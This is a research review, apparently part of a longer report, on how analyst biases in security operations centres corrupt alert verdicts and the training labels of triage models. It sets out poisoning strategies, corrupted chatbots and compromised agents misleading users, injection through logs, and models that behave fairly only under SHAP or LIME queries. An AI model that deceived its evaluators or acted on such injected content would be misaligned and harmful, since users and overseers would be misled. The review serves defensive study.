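The best direct evidence from a SOC is observational. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) asked five junior analysts at a commercial SOC, all master's students with about three months' experience, to think aloud during 400 investigations. Two analysts separately investigated each of 200 alerts. The researchers had produced 22 of the alerts by replaying traffic from ten attacks, and the other 178 were ordinary alerts that did not need escalating.

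The analysts looked at what the affected computer had been doing in 97% of investigations. They considered evidence about the attack itself in 58%, and related alerts, including earlier alerts of the same kind, in only 48%. They often relied on memory for an alert's history. One remarked that "another SSH brute force" had come in, "which happens quite often". (SSH is a way to log in to a computer remotely, and a brute-force attack tries one password after another.) Such remarks were common, but Kersten and colleagues saw an analyst look up how often an alert had occurred before only once.

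Some analysts first looked for evidence that would let them close the alert. One began investigating a scan alert by asking whether the connection log showed a response, hoping the connection had failed. In 24 investigations of harmless alerts, analysts cited a "404" (a web server's reply that a page does not exist) as a direct reason for dismissing the alert.

Much of this apparent confirmation bias may be good practice. A failed connection, unlike the encrypted transfer in the backup example, is strong evidence that an attack did not succeed, and the alerts that analysts dismissed because of a 404 were harmless. But an intruder who controls the server can make it return a misleading 404, and Kersten and colleagues did not test whether that would have fooled anyone.

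Effort may also explain why analysts skipped the history. About a year later, the researchers gave four other junior analysts a tool that listed the kinds of information to consider and ran some of the searches with one click. These analysts considered related alerts in 89% of their 36 investigations, mostly because they checked the history more often. Analysts who skip a check because it is tedious miss the same evidence, but they may not be protecting a belief.

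Analysts took a median of eight actions on alerts from real attacks and four on harmless ones. If the one record that reveals an attack is equally likely to be in any of ten places, checking four of them will find it 40% of the time and checking eight will find it 80% of the time. An intruder would therefore benefit from making an attack look like a harmless alert. The medians do not show that this is possible, since analysts may have taken more actions on real attacks simply because there were more records to read.

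Full-time analysts also seem to rely on familiarity. Some of the analysts Moosmann and colleagues tested confirmed that they had judged an alarm harmless because it felt normal. In one case, which involved developers' ordinary network traffic, 11 of the 12 reached the right verdict but only one gave a valid reason. One participant, who was among the three weakest performers, finished all six cases in 18 of the 30 minutes allowed, expressed high confidence and did not look at details such as addresses and domains. Analysts also complained that information was missing, though nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's list of its computers. The study did not test for confirmation bias, and a sense of what is normal usually served these analysts well.

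### Risk analysts and intelligence analysts

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured the bias directly, but with questionnaires instead of real cases. They tested 71 experts who assess threats such as war, floods and pandemics for a European government, along with 118 master's students. For example, participants chose which evidence they would use to test a rule. Scores ranged from 0, for participants who never chose the confirming answer, to 1, for those who always did.

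The analysts' average bias score was at least 0.35 on every set of questions, and the students' was at least 0.45. No one can score below zero, so even a few mistakes make a group look biased, and comparing the groups is more informative. The analysts showed less bias than the students, even on questions outside their field, which the researchers had not expected. A training session of about 40 minutes lowered the scores in both groups. Participants' opinions of their own bias were unrelated to their scores, so a SOC could not find its most reliable analysts by asking them.

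These analysts spent about a quarter of their working hours on risk analysis and were not spies or incident responders. For intelligence work, Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite reviews of the decision to invade Iraq, which found that American analysts had committed early to the conclusion that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Such reviews describe real, consequential decisions, but their writers already knew that the conclusion was wrong. In *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making*, Lemay argues by analogy that incident response suffers from the same biases as intelligence analysis.

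Researchers have also tried to exploit attackers' own confirmation bias. Charles River Analytics' *Context-driven Interventions through Reasoning about Cyberpsychology Exploitation* (2025) documents one such experiment for a US intelligence research programme that looks for ways to use attackers' biases against them.

### From a planted story to a training label

The SSH remark suggests how an attacker could shape an analyst's first belief. Suppose an intruder with a stolen password sends a server thousands of wrong guesses, a daily occurrence on the internet, and then logs in with the real password. The analyst recognises the alert, opens the log expecting failed logins and finds thousands. If the analyst stops there, they record the alert as harmless, although the same log contains the successful login.

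An intruder could instead use a noisy decoy to give analysts a false explanation for other alerts. The intruder infects a computer at the reception desk with common malware that any security product would detect, and the team removes it. When the real intrusion triggers alerts on nearby computers, analysts may mistake them for leftovers from the incident they have already solved. Cybersecurity Magazine gives a similar example of a team that assumes an intrusion began with phishing and overlooks login records and odd activity in cloud accounts.

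The decoy is riskier for the intruder because it could make the team search harder if it leaves questions open. In Sunde and Dror's experiment, participants given an ambiguous reason for suspicion found more traces. A dull, familiar alert avoids that problem, but the intruder has to know what the team finds familiar. Password guessing is probably familiar to the team running almost any server on the internet, but imitating a company's backups would take some knowledge of its network.

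| Step | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider triggers a familiar kind of alert | Password-guessing alerts in the SOC that Kersten and colleagues observed | Demonstrated |
| The analyst accepts the familiar explanation | Junior analysts recalled an alert's history without checking it | Demonstrated for genuine alerts, inferred for planted ones |
| The explanation makes the analyst find less | Sunde and Dror's examiners found the fewest traces after the framing story | Suggested for forensic examiners, inferred for SOC analysts |
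| The analyst gives the wrong verdict | Fingerprint examiners changed earlier judgements | Demonstrated in another profession, inferred here |
| The verdict becomes a training label | Triage systems that learn from analysts' decisions | Demonstrated |
| The label changes the model in the attacker's favour | Experiments in which researchers supplied the wrong labels | Demonstrated for supplied labels, inferred for labels from misled analysts |

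The evidence comes from different people doing different tasks, so multiplying the results would not give the chance that a whole attack succeeds. The third and fourth steps are the weakest, because they require a planted story to change what a security analyst finds and decides.

The way a SOC divides work can make a mistaken dismissal more likely to last than a false alarm. In the SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied, junior analysts passed suspected attacks to a senior colleague and dismissed the rest. The senior colleague could correct a false alarm but would not normally see an attack that a junior analyst had dismissed. If a model were trained on those verdicts, the errors that help an intruder would be more likely to remain in its training data. If the system also stored analysts' reasons, the false explanation could enter the training data along with the wrong label.

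In a 2019 editorial that The Justice Gap quotes, Dror warned that bias can grow as it passes from one part of a forensic investigation to the next. He was writing about people influencing one another, but retraining could have a similar effect. A model that had learned to treat the disguised login as harmless would give the next such login a lower score, and the next analyst would start with even more reason to believe the familiar explanation.

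## Automation bias when the model advises the analyst

Many triage tools now recommend a verdict as well as ranking alerts, and some explain the verdict in writing. An analyst who accepts the recommendation without checking it may be using a good tool sensibly or showing automation bias. Either way, the verdict can become a training label, so that the next model learns from the current model's advice recorded as a human decision.

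### Wrong advice and missing warnings

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces, then tests whether language models defer to other security tools as people do. People make an error of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when an analyst closes a malicious login because the tool described it as routine administration. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, as when an analyst never looks at the login because no alert appeared.

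An error of commission adds an explicit wrong label to the training data. An error of omission usually leaves no verdict, so the damage depends on whether the system labels unexamined items benign by default.

Complacency means monitoring a machine too little. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that it arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, as happens on most SOC shifts. Complacency causes no mistakes as long as the tool is right. An analyst who reads every log can still show automation bias by giving the tool's verdict too much weight. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice or training does not eliminate them. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias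 and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, warn that analysts who rely too heavily on automation stop looking for evidence that could confirm or contradict its output.

Trusting an accurate tool is not in itself automation bias. Suppose a tool judges 98% of alerts correctly, an analyst judges 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the tool is right about 84% of the time. An analyst with no reason to doubt the tool should then follow it, so an occasional wrong verdict does not prove bias. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without the advice. Rosbach and colleagues could count harmful switches because each pathologist had already judged the same images alone.

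### From advice to label

*CORTEX* (2025) notes that conventional triage tools learn from analysts' earlier decisions. If analysts see such a tool's verdicts before they decide on the next alerts, the tool influences its own future training data.

Suppose a model labels 2,000 alerts as malicious or benign and is right about 1,900 of them. Analysts accept every correct label and 70 of the 100 wrong ones. Those 70 errors return to training as if a person had confirmed them. For comparison, suppose the same analysts would misjudge 10% of the alerts without the model's suggestions, whether or not the model was right about them.

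| | Analysts work alone | Analysts see the suggestion first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on the 1,900 alerts the model gets right | 190 | 0 |
| Wrong labels on the 100 alerts the model gets wrong | 10 | 70 |
| All wrong labels | 200 | 70 |
| Model's accuracy, measured against these labels | 86% | 98.5% |

The advice removes almost two thirds of the wrong labels, so a manager who looks at overall accuracy will be pleased with the tool. But on the alerts that the model gets wrong, the number of wrong labels rises from 10 to 70. A capable attacker will try to send such cases by adjusting the malware until the model misses it. Measured against these labels, the model also appears more accurate than its true 95%.

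The effect on later models depends on how they learn. Suppose the 100 wrong suggestions all concern one kind of alert, and another 100 alerts of that kind arrive after each retraining. A model that follows the majority of its labels will keep getting all of them wrong as long as analysts accept more than half of its wrong suggestions. If the model's error rate instead falls to the share of wrong labels in the latest batch, the number of wrong suggestions drops from 100 to 70, then to 49 and 34. Labels from analysts working alone would have reduced that number to 10 after one retraining.

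Some safeguards fail here or make matters worse. A check for labels that disagree with the current model would flag the 30 corrections and pass the 70 errors. Sophos's rule against training on automatically closed alerts would not help either, because a suggestion an analyst approved looks like a human verdict. A detector like the one Miller and colleagues built, which counted a reviewer's benign verdict ten times, would give each approved mistake extra weight.

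In the crowd-worker experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, grading the language model against labels it had influenced inflated its F1 score on some themes by as much as 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect would probably be smaller for malware, because labeling malware leaves less room for opinion.

A tool can also influence labels without recommending one. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant on records of past investigations to suggest which evidence, such as packet counts, to open for a new alert. The assistant shows evidence for and against each kind of attack and leaves the verdict to the user. In a test with 13 non-experts, it improved accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time per alert by 24%. This design should reduce errors of commission. But if earlier analysts habitually skipped the log that would have exposed an intrusion, the assistant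 could learn to leave it out too. This is conjecture, because the training records came from simulated analysts.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion in a working SOC that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, while analysts keep the final decision. The researchers told analysts to treat its output as support rather than as an authoritative judgement. An analyst can check every statement in such a draft, but will not easily notice a log entry that the companion failed to fetch.

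### Security tasks with a language model's help

In experiments on security tasks, people generally do better with a language model's help, though it misleads some of them. Most participants have been students or other non-experts.

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 34 people to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones, and 24 people with computer science training to tell intrusions from normal network traffic. None were professional analysts. Each participant judged half the items alone and half with a chatbot. With the chatbot, the detection rate rose from 91% to 94% for phishing and from 59% to 75% for intrusions, and precision improved by four to six percentage points. The intrusion group always worked alone first, so practice may explain part of its gain.

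Participants switched from a correct answer to the chatbot's wrong one in three phishing cases and five intrusion cases. They switched from a wrong answer to its correct one in 14 cases on each task. Only 9% of the chatbot's responses about emails and 13% of those about traffic were incorrect, so participants had few chances to accept wrong advice, and the counts do not show how often people accept it when they get it.

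The traffic results should interest an intruder more. On its own, the chatbot never flagged normal traffic as an intrusion but missed half of the intrusions, so participants who followed its mistakes probably dismissed real attacks.

Confident wording made participants more likely to follow the chatbot, even when it was wrong. In the phishing task, a definite answer multiplied the odds that a participant took the chatbot's advice by about 4.8 (e^1.57, where 1.57 is the regression coefficient). Both chatbots used models from 2023, and current models make fewer such mistakes. But people may overlook rare bad advice as they overlook rare attacks, which would make the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

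Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students who worked unaided with ten who could use any language model. The groups differed most on a legitimate message, which 18% of the unaided students and 88% of the others classified correctly. On one hard question, where the right answer was sharing threat intelligence, several students with a model chose something else. The paper also states that these students often matched redundancy (spare systems) to the wrong threats, but its chart shows all of them matching it to ransomware, which the paper describes as a good fit. The evidence that models misled students on hard tasks therefore comes mainly from one question and ten students.

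That chart also shows that, for two of the four defences, every student with a model chose the same threat, while the unaided students spread their answers over all four threats. As with the crowd workers who labelled quotations, a majority vote would not remove a mistake that everyone shared.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) came closer to SOC work. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts. Every alert came with an AI recommendation and one of four kinds of explanation.

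| Explanation | Correct verdicts | Verdicts changed after reading it | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A display of the AI's confidence | 65% | 12% | 18.4 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 18% | 16.7 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 19% | 21.2 |
| Confidence, with the reasoning on request | 82% | 23% | 19.1 |

Participants worked fastest with the written reasoning, but novices tended to trust it too much. Explanations that let participants explore what would change the recommendation took longer to use but led to more accurate verdicts. This fits earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easier than doing the task alone. Rajhans did not report separate results for wrong recommendations, and no participants judged alerts without a recommendation,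 so the experiment shows that presentation matters but does not measure how much harm bad advice does.

A tool's early performance may also affect how closely analysts check its advice. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) ran simulated triage sessions that included deliberately misleading cases. Participants who first saw a run of correct recommendations often began accepting the tool's advice almost automatically. Those who saw an early error kept checking and overriding the tool even after it had improved. An intruder might therefore wait to act until analysts trust a new tool.

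However, the paper also states that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how the study could compare people who saw errors early with people who did not. Beck and colleagues did vary whether the first suggestions were right or wrong, and they found no effect on later answers.

### Verdicts without good reasons

A SOC might try to catch automatic acceptance by asking analysts to justify their verdicts. The experiment by Moosmann and colleagues suggests that this would be a weak check. It shows how well 12 full-time analysts could explain verdicts they had reached themselves, but it did not test AI advice. The researchers prohibited AI tools, which the analysts' SOC did not use anyway.

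Of the 72 answers, 60 (83%) gave the correct verdict, but only 22 (31%) also gave a valid explanation. The paper's headline figure of 39% is the share of valid explanations among the 57 correct verdicts that came with any explanation. (The results for the six cases add up to 23 valid explanations, so one of the counts is slightly off.) Of the 12 answers without a correct verdict, nine were wrong and three were missing. Two of the six cases were real threats, and four of the 24 answers about them dismissed the threat as a false alarm.

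Some analysts justified their verdicts with a machine's output. They copied text from the monitoring platform or repeated the alert's name, "Suspected Botnet". Others wrote that the security software had recognised the tool as malicious, which would justify any alert from that software. Their verdicts were right, so this does not demonstrate automation bias, but a supervisor reading these explanations could not tell whether the analyst had checked anything.

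### Distrust and useful advice

People do not always defer to machines. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026), 57 master's students each read eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. The researchers attributed the final recommendation to either a human expert or an AI algorithm. Students disagreed with the recommendation more often when they thought it came from AI, although they rated the two sources as equally biased. Students with more security expertise were more inclined to agree with the recommendation.

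Analysts who distrust the model can also corrupt its training data. In the experiments by Tariq and colleagues, participants kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 14 cases and gave up a correct answer in eight. An analyst who ignores a correct warning adds a wrong benign label, as does one who accepts a wrong benign verdict from the model.

Working analysts may not use AI advice enough for it to shape many labels. Slavova and Zhauniarovich interviewed 15 people at a large financial organisation, including security analysts and data scientists, and found that staff made little use of their AI tools, partly because they mistrusted them and lacked good ways to give feedback. CSIRO (2025), Australia's national science agency, analysed a ten-month trial in which 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, or about seven per analyst per month.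 Most of the questions concerned routine tasks such as interpreting technical data or editing text.

Better explanations from tools could change analysts' attitudes. For *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), Rastogi, Pant and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants said they would accept even a less accurate model's output if its explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. The researchers did not observe whether participants would act on these stated preferences. If they did, a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict would be particularly dangerous.

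Good advice can also bring large gains. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested the company's agent for helping analysts judge emails that users have reported as phishing. Analysts with the agent were 77% more accurate in their verdicts than a control group and found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not simply accept the agent's verdicts that emails were malicious.

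More accurate verdicts would also give the next model better training data. But an intruder needs analysts to accept a benign verdict on a malicious email. Because the agent reorders the queue and analysts' attention follows that order, an email it wrongly labels harmless might get less scrutiny than before.

Models can also catch what people overlook. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes an annotation project in which annotators made a first judgement before seeing the model's output. The model correctly identified several examples that they had missed.

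### Advice corrupted on purpose

In most of these experiments, any wrong advice came from the model's own mistakes. But Malamas and Koutras planted misleading cases, and in two other studies researchers played an attacker who had corrupted the model itself.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people who were not security professionals to set up a work laptop using a chatbot's advice. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three of five tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it.

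Participants were more suspicious when they knew something about the subject. Most distrusted the advice to leave the disk unencrypted or disable the screen lock, but four of the six who rated the advice to run several antivirus programs at once trusted it. Distrust did not always stop them from following the chatbot. One participant changed the firewall as instructed despite having "little confidence" that the instructions were correct. An analyst could likewise approve a verdict despite doubting it, and the label would not record the doubt. Unlike an analyst, the participants had no internet access and could not check the advice elsewhere.

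In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks with AI agents that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and in some scenarios experts in the field were more susceptible than others. The tasks included choosing job candidates and working with code, but not triaging security alerts.

Neither study measured how corrupted advice affects SOC analysts' verdicts or a model trained on those verdicts. But in five of the nine scenarios that Li and colleagues built, the attack reached the agent through material it had to read, such as a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. *Poisoning the Watchtower* describes attacking a language model in the same way, through the security logs it reads.

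## Misleading features and forged evidence

A badly chosen feature affects how the model scores every file, whereas a wrong verdict adds one bad example to the training data. Analysts choose features partly from expertise. According to Talos, Cisco's threat research group, analysts who want to know who was behind an attack compare the attackers' methods, their choice of victims, the platforms they used, the traces they left and the malware itself. Analysts also search past cases for properties that were common in attacks and rare elsewhere, which software can do for them. Explanation tools also help by estimating how much each feature contributed to a model's score. An attacker can forge the traces that experts look for, plant a useless property in the past cases and, with enough access, change what an explanation tool shows.

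### A property the attacker can drop

In a red herring attack, the attacker gives malware a conspicuous property it does not need, waits until the defender's detector depends on that property, and then omits it from later malware. Every label stays correct, so this is a form of clean-label poisoning.

Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled files, of which 100 are password-stealing malware and 900 are harmless. All the malicious files read the passwords saved in the browser, but so do 45 of the harmless ones, such as password managers and backup tools. The attacker has also put an odd string of text into 95 of the malicious files, and no harmless file contains it.

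| Detection rule | Malware caught now | Harmless files flagged | Malware caught after the attacker drops the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag files that contain the string | 95 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0 of 100 |
| Flag files that read saved passwords | 100 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 100 of 100 |

A team that cannot tolerate a 5% false positive rate will choose the string, and its past cases support that choice. Combining the rules does not help, because a rule that requires both properties also catches nothing once the string is gone, and a rule that accepts either one flags the same 45 harmless files. To avoid this mistake, the team would have to find out whether the malware can work without the string, which the counts cannot show.

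Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, devised an attack on Polygraph, a system that automatically wrote detection signatures for worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves. One version of Polygraph found the byte strings common to all captured samples of a worm and blocked traffic containing all of them. If every copy of a worm carries the same 400 useless strings, the signature will require all 400. The attacker then drops one string, and the signature misses every new copy until the defender captures a sample and updates it, after which the attacker drops another.

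The researchers calculated how far such a worm would spread among a million vulnerable machines if the defender could capture samples at 1,000 internet addresses. Between captures, the worm infects about a thousandth of the still-clean machines. They assumed that Polygraph needs five samples to write a correct signature for an ordinary worm, by which time the worm has infected 4,990 machines. If the worm has 400 strings to drop, the defender needs 400 samples, and the infected share reaches 1 − 0.999^400, or 33%. The researchers also assumed that the defender recognises every sample and distributes each new signature instantly, which favours the defender.

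Dropping strings one at a time requires the attacker to know when the defender has updated the signature. In a simpler version, each copy of the worm carries each of 400 strings with probability *p*. The expected number of strings that appear in all *s* captured samples by chance is *k* = 400 × *p*^*s*. The signature requires all of these strings, so it misses a share 1 − *p*^*k* of new copies. With *p* = 0.995 and 100 samples, *k* is about 242 and the signature misses 70% of new copies. Newsome and colleagues built this version around a real flaw in a web server, hiding the strings in 800 bytes of padding that the exploit already needed, and the miss rates they measured matched the formula.

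Other detectors were harder to fool. Hamsa, a later system that stopped adding strings once a signature caused few enough false alarms, missed only 5% under the same conditions. The attack failed completely against a version of Polygraph that added up evidence instead of requiring every string. That version raised a file's score for each suspicious string it contained but did not lower the score for missing ones. Its threshold depended on harmless traffic, which did not contain the useless strings. When the worm dropped those strings, its score therefore only returned to what it would have been without the attack. If the designers had set the threshold just low enough to catch every known worm sample, the strings would have raised the threshold and the attack would have worked.

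David Miller and colleagues nevertheless describe red herrings as effective against naive Bayes spam filters, which also add up evidence from separate words. In their account, the attacker sends spam full of unusual words from an address that the filter already blocks, then omits those words from spam sent from other addresses. They blame using a single model for all spam and suggest adding a separate component for each new kind of spam, so that the planted words affect only one component. Both accounts can be right, because the outcome depends on how a filter sets its threshold and whether it treats a missing spam word as evidence that a message is legitimate.

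Software chose the features in all these attacks, and Newsome and colleagues did not test human analysts. An analyst writing a detection rule might wonder what the odd string is for, but one in a hurry might welcome it because it is easy to find and never causes a false alarm.

The researchers do suggest how spam full of ordinary words could put pressure on the person who labels it. If the words are typical of job offers, a user who fears losing real offers to the filter may hesitate to mark the messages as spam. (The similarly named *RedHerring Attack* (2025) has another aim. It makes a tool for detecting manipulated text raise false alarms, so that human moderators stop trusting the tool.)

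### The forged fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, malware disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It shut down Wi-Fi, display monitors and the official website, so some visitors could not print their tickets. Organisers restored the systems within several hours, according to the International cyber law: interactive toolkit's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. Within days, different research teams had blamed Russia, China and North Korea, as Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) recounts.

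The strongest evidence against North Korea came from a part of the file called the Rich header. Securelist's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains that Microsoft's standard programming tools write this record near the start of most Windows programs they build. The record lists the tools used to build the program, their build numbers and how many items each produced. For example, a program made from three C++ source files has an entry for the C++ compiler with a count of three. Microsoft has not officially documented the record.

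A Rich header can serve as a fingerprint because unrelated projects seldom combine the same tool versions in the same quantities. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in malware from Bluenoroff, a branch of the Lazarus hacking group, which researchers link to North Korea. Kaspersky found no other file, clean or malicious, with the same fingerprint. Kaspersky's press release says its researchers preliminarily concluded that Lazarus was responsible, but its Securelist post says the match had felt like a false flag from the beginning.

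Kaspersky's researchers had also investigated an affected site in South Korea, where they found details that did not fit Lazarus's usual methods, so they rechecked the header against the program's code. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's programming software. But the code referred to a system library that did not exist when that version was current, and it had a startup routine that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The header had no entries for Visual Studio 2010, and the file did not contain the Visual Studio 6 code that the header listed. When the researchers built nearly the same code with Visual Studio 2010, the resulting header was completely different. They concluded that the attackers had copied the header from the Bluenoroff malware.

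Another sample supported this conclusion. Someone in France had uploaded it to a scanning service a few hours after the attack, and its header appeared genuine. The sample lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting down the computer. If its timestamp is accurate, the attackers built it after the attack on the hotels in Pyeongchang. Securelist suggests they were in a hurry and forgot to fake the header.

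A perfect match is strong evidence against coincidence, but copying would also produce one. Suppose that half of Lazarus's tools carry a certain header and that one in a million unrelated files carries it by accident. A match would then be 500,000 times as likely if Lazarus made the file as if someone else did. But if one in a hundred other attackers would copy the header on purpose, the ratio falls to about 50. Even if accidental matches were rarer still, the ratio would barely rise.

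An investigator who did not know that attackers forged Rich headers could have blamed Lazarus without being biased. Kaspersky knew of no earlier case of Rich headers being used to identify an attacker. The forgers counted on an expert finding the header and trusting it.

Talos worked through other clues, which pointed to several different groups.

| Clue in Olympic Destroyer | Suggested link | Why the clue was weak |
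|---|---|---|
| A check for a file named much like those in malware used against a Bangladeshi bank | Lazarus | The names were public |
| Wiping only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Lazarus | A description of the routine was public |
| 18.5% of its code shared with a password-stealing tool | APT3, a hacking group | The tool was based on Mimikatz, a program anyone can download |
| A function for generating encryption keys that reportedly only one group had used | APT10, another hacking group | Talos thought it might be a real slip by the author |
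| Code structures from a public exploit, loaded but never used | NotPetya, malware from 2017 | They could be a trap or the remains of an unfinished function |

Experts also disagreed about how strong the wiping routine was as evidence. Talos considered it stronger than the file name, while Securelist called it only a weak link, partly because Bluenoroff's version also renamed and deleted the files. Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and did not allow "unambiguous attribution". It held that the attackers had planted misleading clues, and urged analysts to question any attribution based on software alone.

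More than two years later, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) officially blamed Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and described its attempt to pass as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged the unit "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020) announced charges against six officers of the unit and accused two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. No court had tested the charges at the time.

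Investigators in this case wanted to know who had made the malware, and nobody doubted that it was malicious. None of these accounts describes a model trained on the forged header, but the same trick could affect one. If an analyst had labelled the wiper as Lazarus malware, a classifier that sorts malware by its makers could have learned from both the wrong label and the copied header. An attacker who wanted malware to pass as harmless could instead copy the header of a popular legitimate program.

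Kaspersky's method of exposing the forgery also applies to model features. The researchers compared a property that anyone could copy with code that the program needed in order to run. This comparison took experts time and required access to a computer that the attackers had compromised. An analyst with a few minutes per alert doesn't have that time or access.

### Tests that nobody runs

An analyst's expectations can also keep a useful feature out of the training data by leading the analyst to skip the test that would measure it. Toxicologists face a similar choice when they decide which drugs to test for after a death. Hamnett and Dror studied this choice in the second of two experiments in *The effect of contextual information on decision-making in forensic toxicology*. The 53 participants were third-year students of forensic science and forensic chemistry who had been trained in choosing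 tests.

Each participant read five short case histories and ticked the tests they wanted. The options included alcohol, common illegal drugs, prescription medicines and newer designer drugs. Everyone learned the same circumstances and the sex of the dead person. Sixteen participants learned nothing more, while groups of 17 and 20 also learned the person's age and ethnicity. In a single-vehicle crash, for example, the dead man was Black and 18 in one version and white and 74 in the other.

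These details changed which tests participants chose, commonly a screen for medicines when the person was old and tests for drugs of abuse when the person was young. Age and ethnicity changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also had no correct answers, so it shows that the details changed what people looked for, but not that they led to more mistakes. Age can be a sensible guide to which drugs someone may have taken, though Hamnett and Dror want laboratories to base such rules on research rather than a toxicologist's impressions. As in Sunde and Dror's experiment, nobody had chosen the details to mislead the participants.

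Hamnett and Dror also warn of circular reasoning. A laboratory that tests only one group for a drug will come to believe that only this group uses it. The same could happen to a security team that trusts digital signatures. Suppose it receives 1,000 signed and 1,000 unsigned programs, and 50 in each group show malicious behavior only when run in a sandbox. Analysts run 90% of the unsigned programs there but only 10% of the signed ones, chosen at random, so they find about 45 of the malicious unsigned programs and about five of the signed ones.

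Malware now seems nine times as common among unsigned programs as among signed ones, although it is equally common in both groups. If the system labels every unexamined program benign, about 45 malicious signed programs enter the training data with that label. The next model will then treat a signature as better evidence of safety than it is. An intruder with a stolen signing certificate would benefit even if no analyst examined the intruder's files.

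### Explanations that point to the wrong features

Many analysts use a tool called SHAP to see which features a malware detector relies on. It starts from the model's average score, reveals a file's features one at a time and measures how much each one changes the expected score. These changes depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

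*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) shows that this credit can go to features the detector never uses. Suppose a detector looks only at how random a file's bytes are, and this raises one file's score by 0.8 above the average. If randomness is the only feature in the data, it gets a credit of 0.8. Someone then adds three columns that record the same information in other forms. The detector ignores them, so its scores stay the same. But whichever of the four columns SHAP reveals first also reveals what the others contain, so it gets all the credit. Each column comes first in a quarter of the possible orders, so SHAP credits each with 0.2. An analyst who keeps only features with a credit above 0.3 would discard all four, including the one the detector needs.

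When a dataset has *m* equivalent columns, the credit given to the one the detector uses falls to 1/*m* of its original value. Mohseni and colleagues proved this for conditional SHAP, then added redundant features to a standard collection of Windows files. Credit moved away from the features the detectors used, roughly as the formula predicted, while the detectors performed as well as before. The main alternative, interventional SHAP, fills in hidden features with values from other files, so it tests the detector on combinations of feature values unlike those of any real program.

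The credit that conditional SHAP assigns to a feature the model doesn't use also depends on the mix of files in the data. With a different mix, a feature that seemed to indicate malware can seem to indicate a benign file. Attackers supply some of those files, so they might be able to influence the result, but Mohseni and colleagues did not study an adversary.

A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial inputs that explanation tools use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a model that discriminates when given real data but behaves acceptably on the artificial queries of SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, so its explanations look fair. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the deception worked against both tools in experiments on predicting income and reoffending, with little loss of accuracy.

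In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether such explanations also mislead people. They first asked 47 law students which information a model should use when advising judges on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender and favored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, and wrote three sets of simple rules to imitate it, each of which matched its decisions in 97% to 99% of cases.

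In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the real model or one set of rules and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The real model, which used race and gender | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Rules with none of those four features | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

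Rules can imitate a model without mentioning the features it uses, because other features contain much of the same information. If two features always have the same value, a rule based on one will perfectly match a model based on the other. For example, a triage model might dismiss alerts from one user account, and a reviewer might approve it because its explanation mentions only that user's department.

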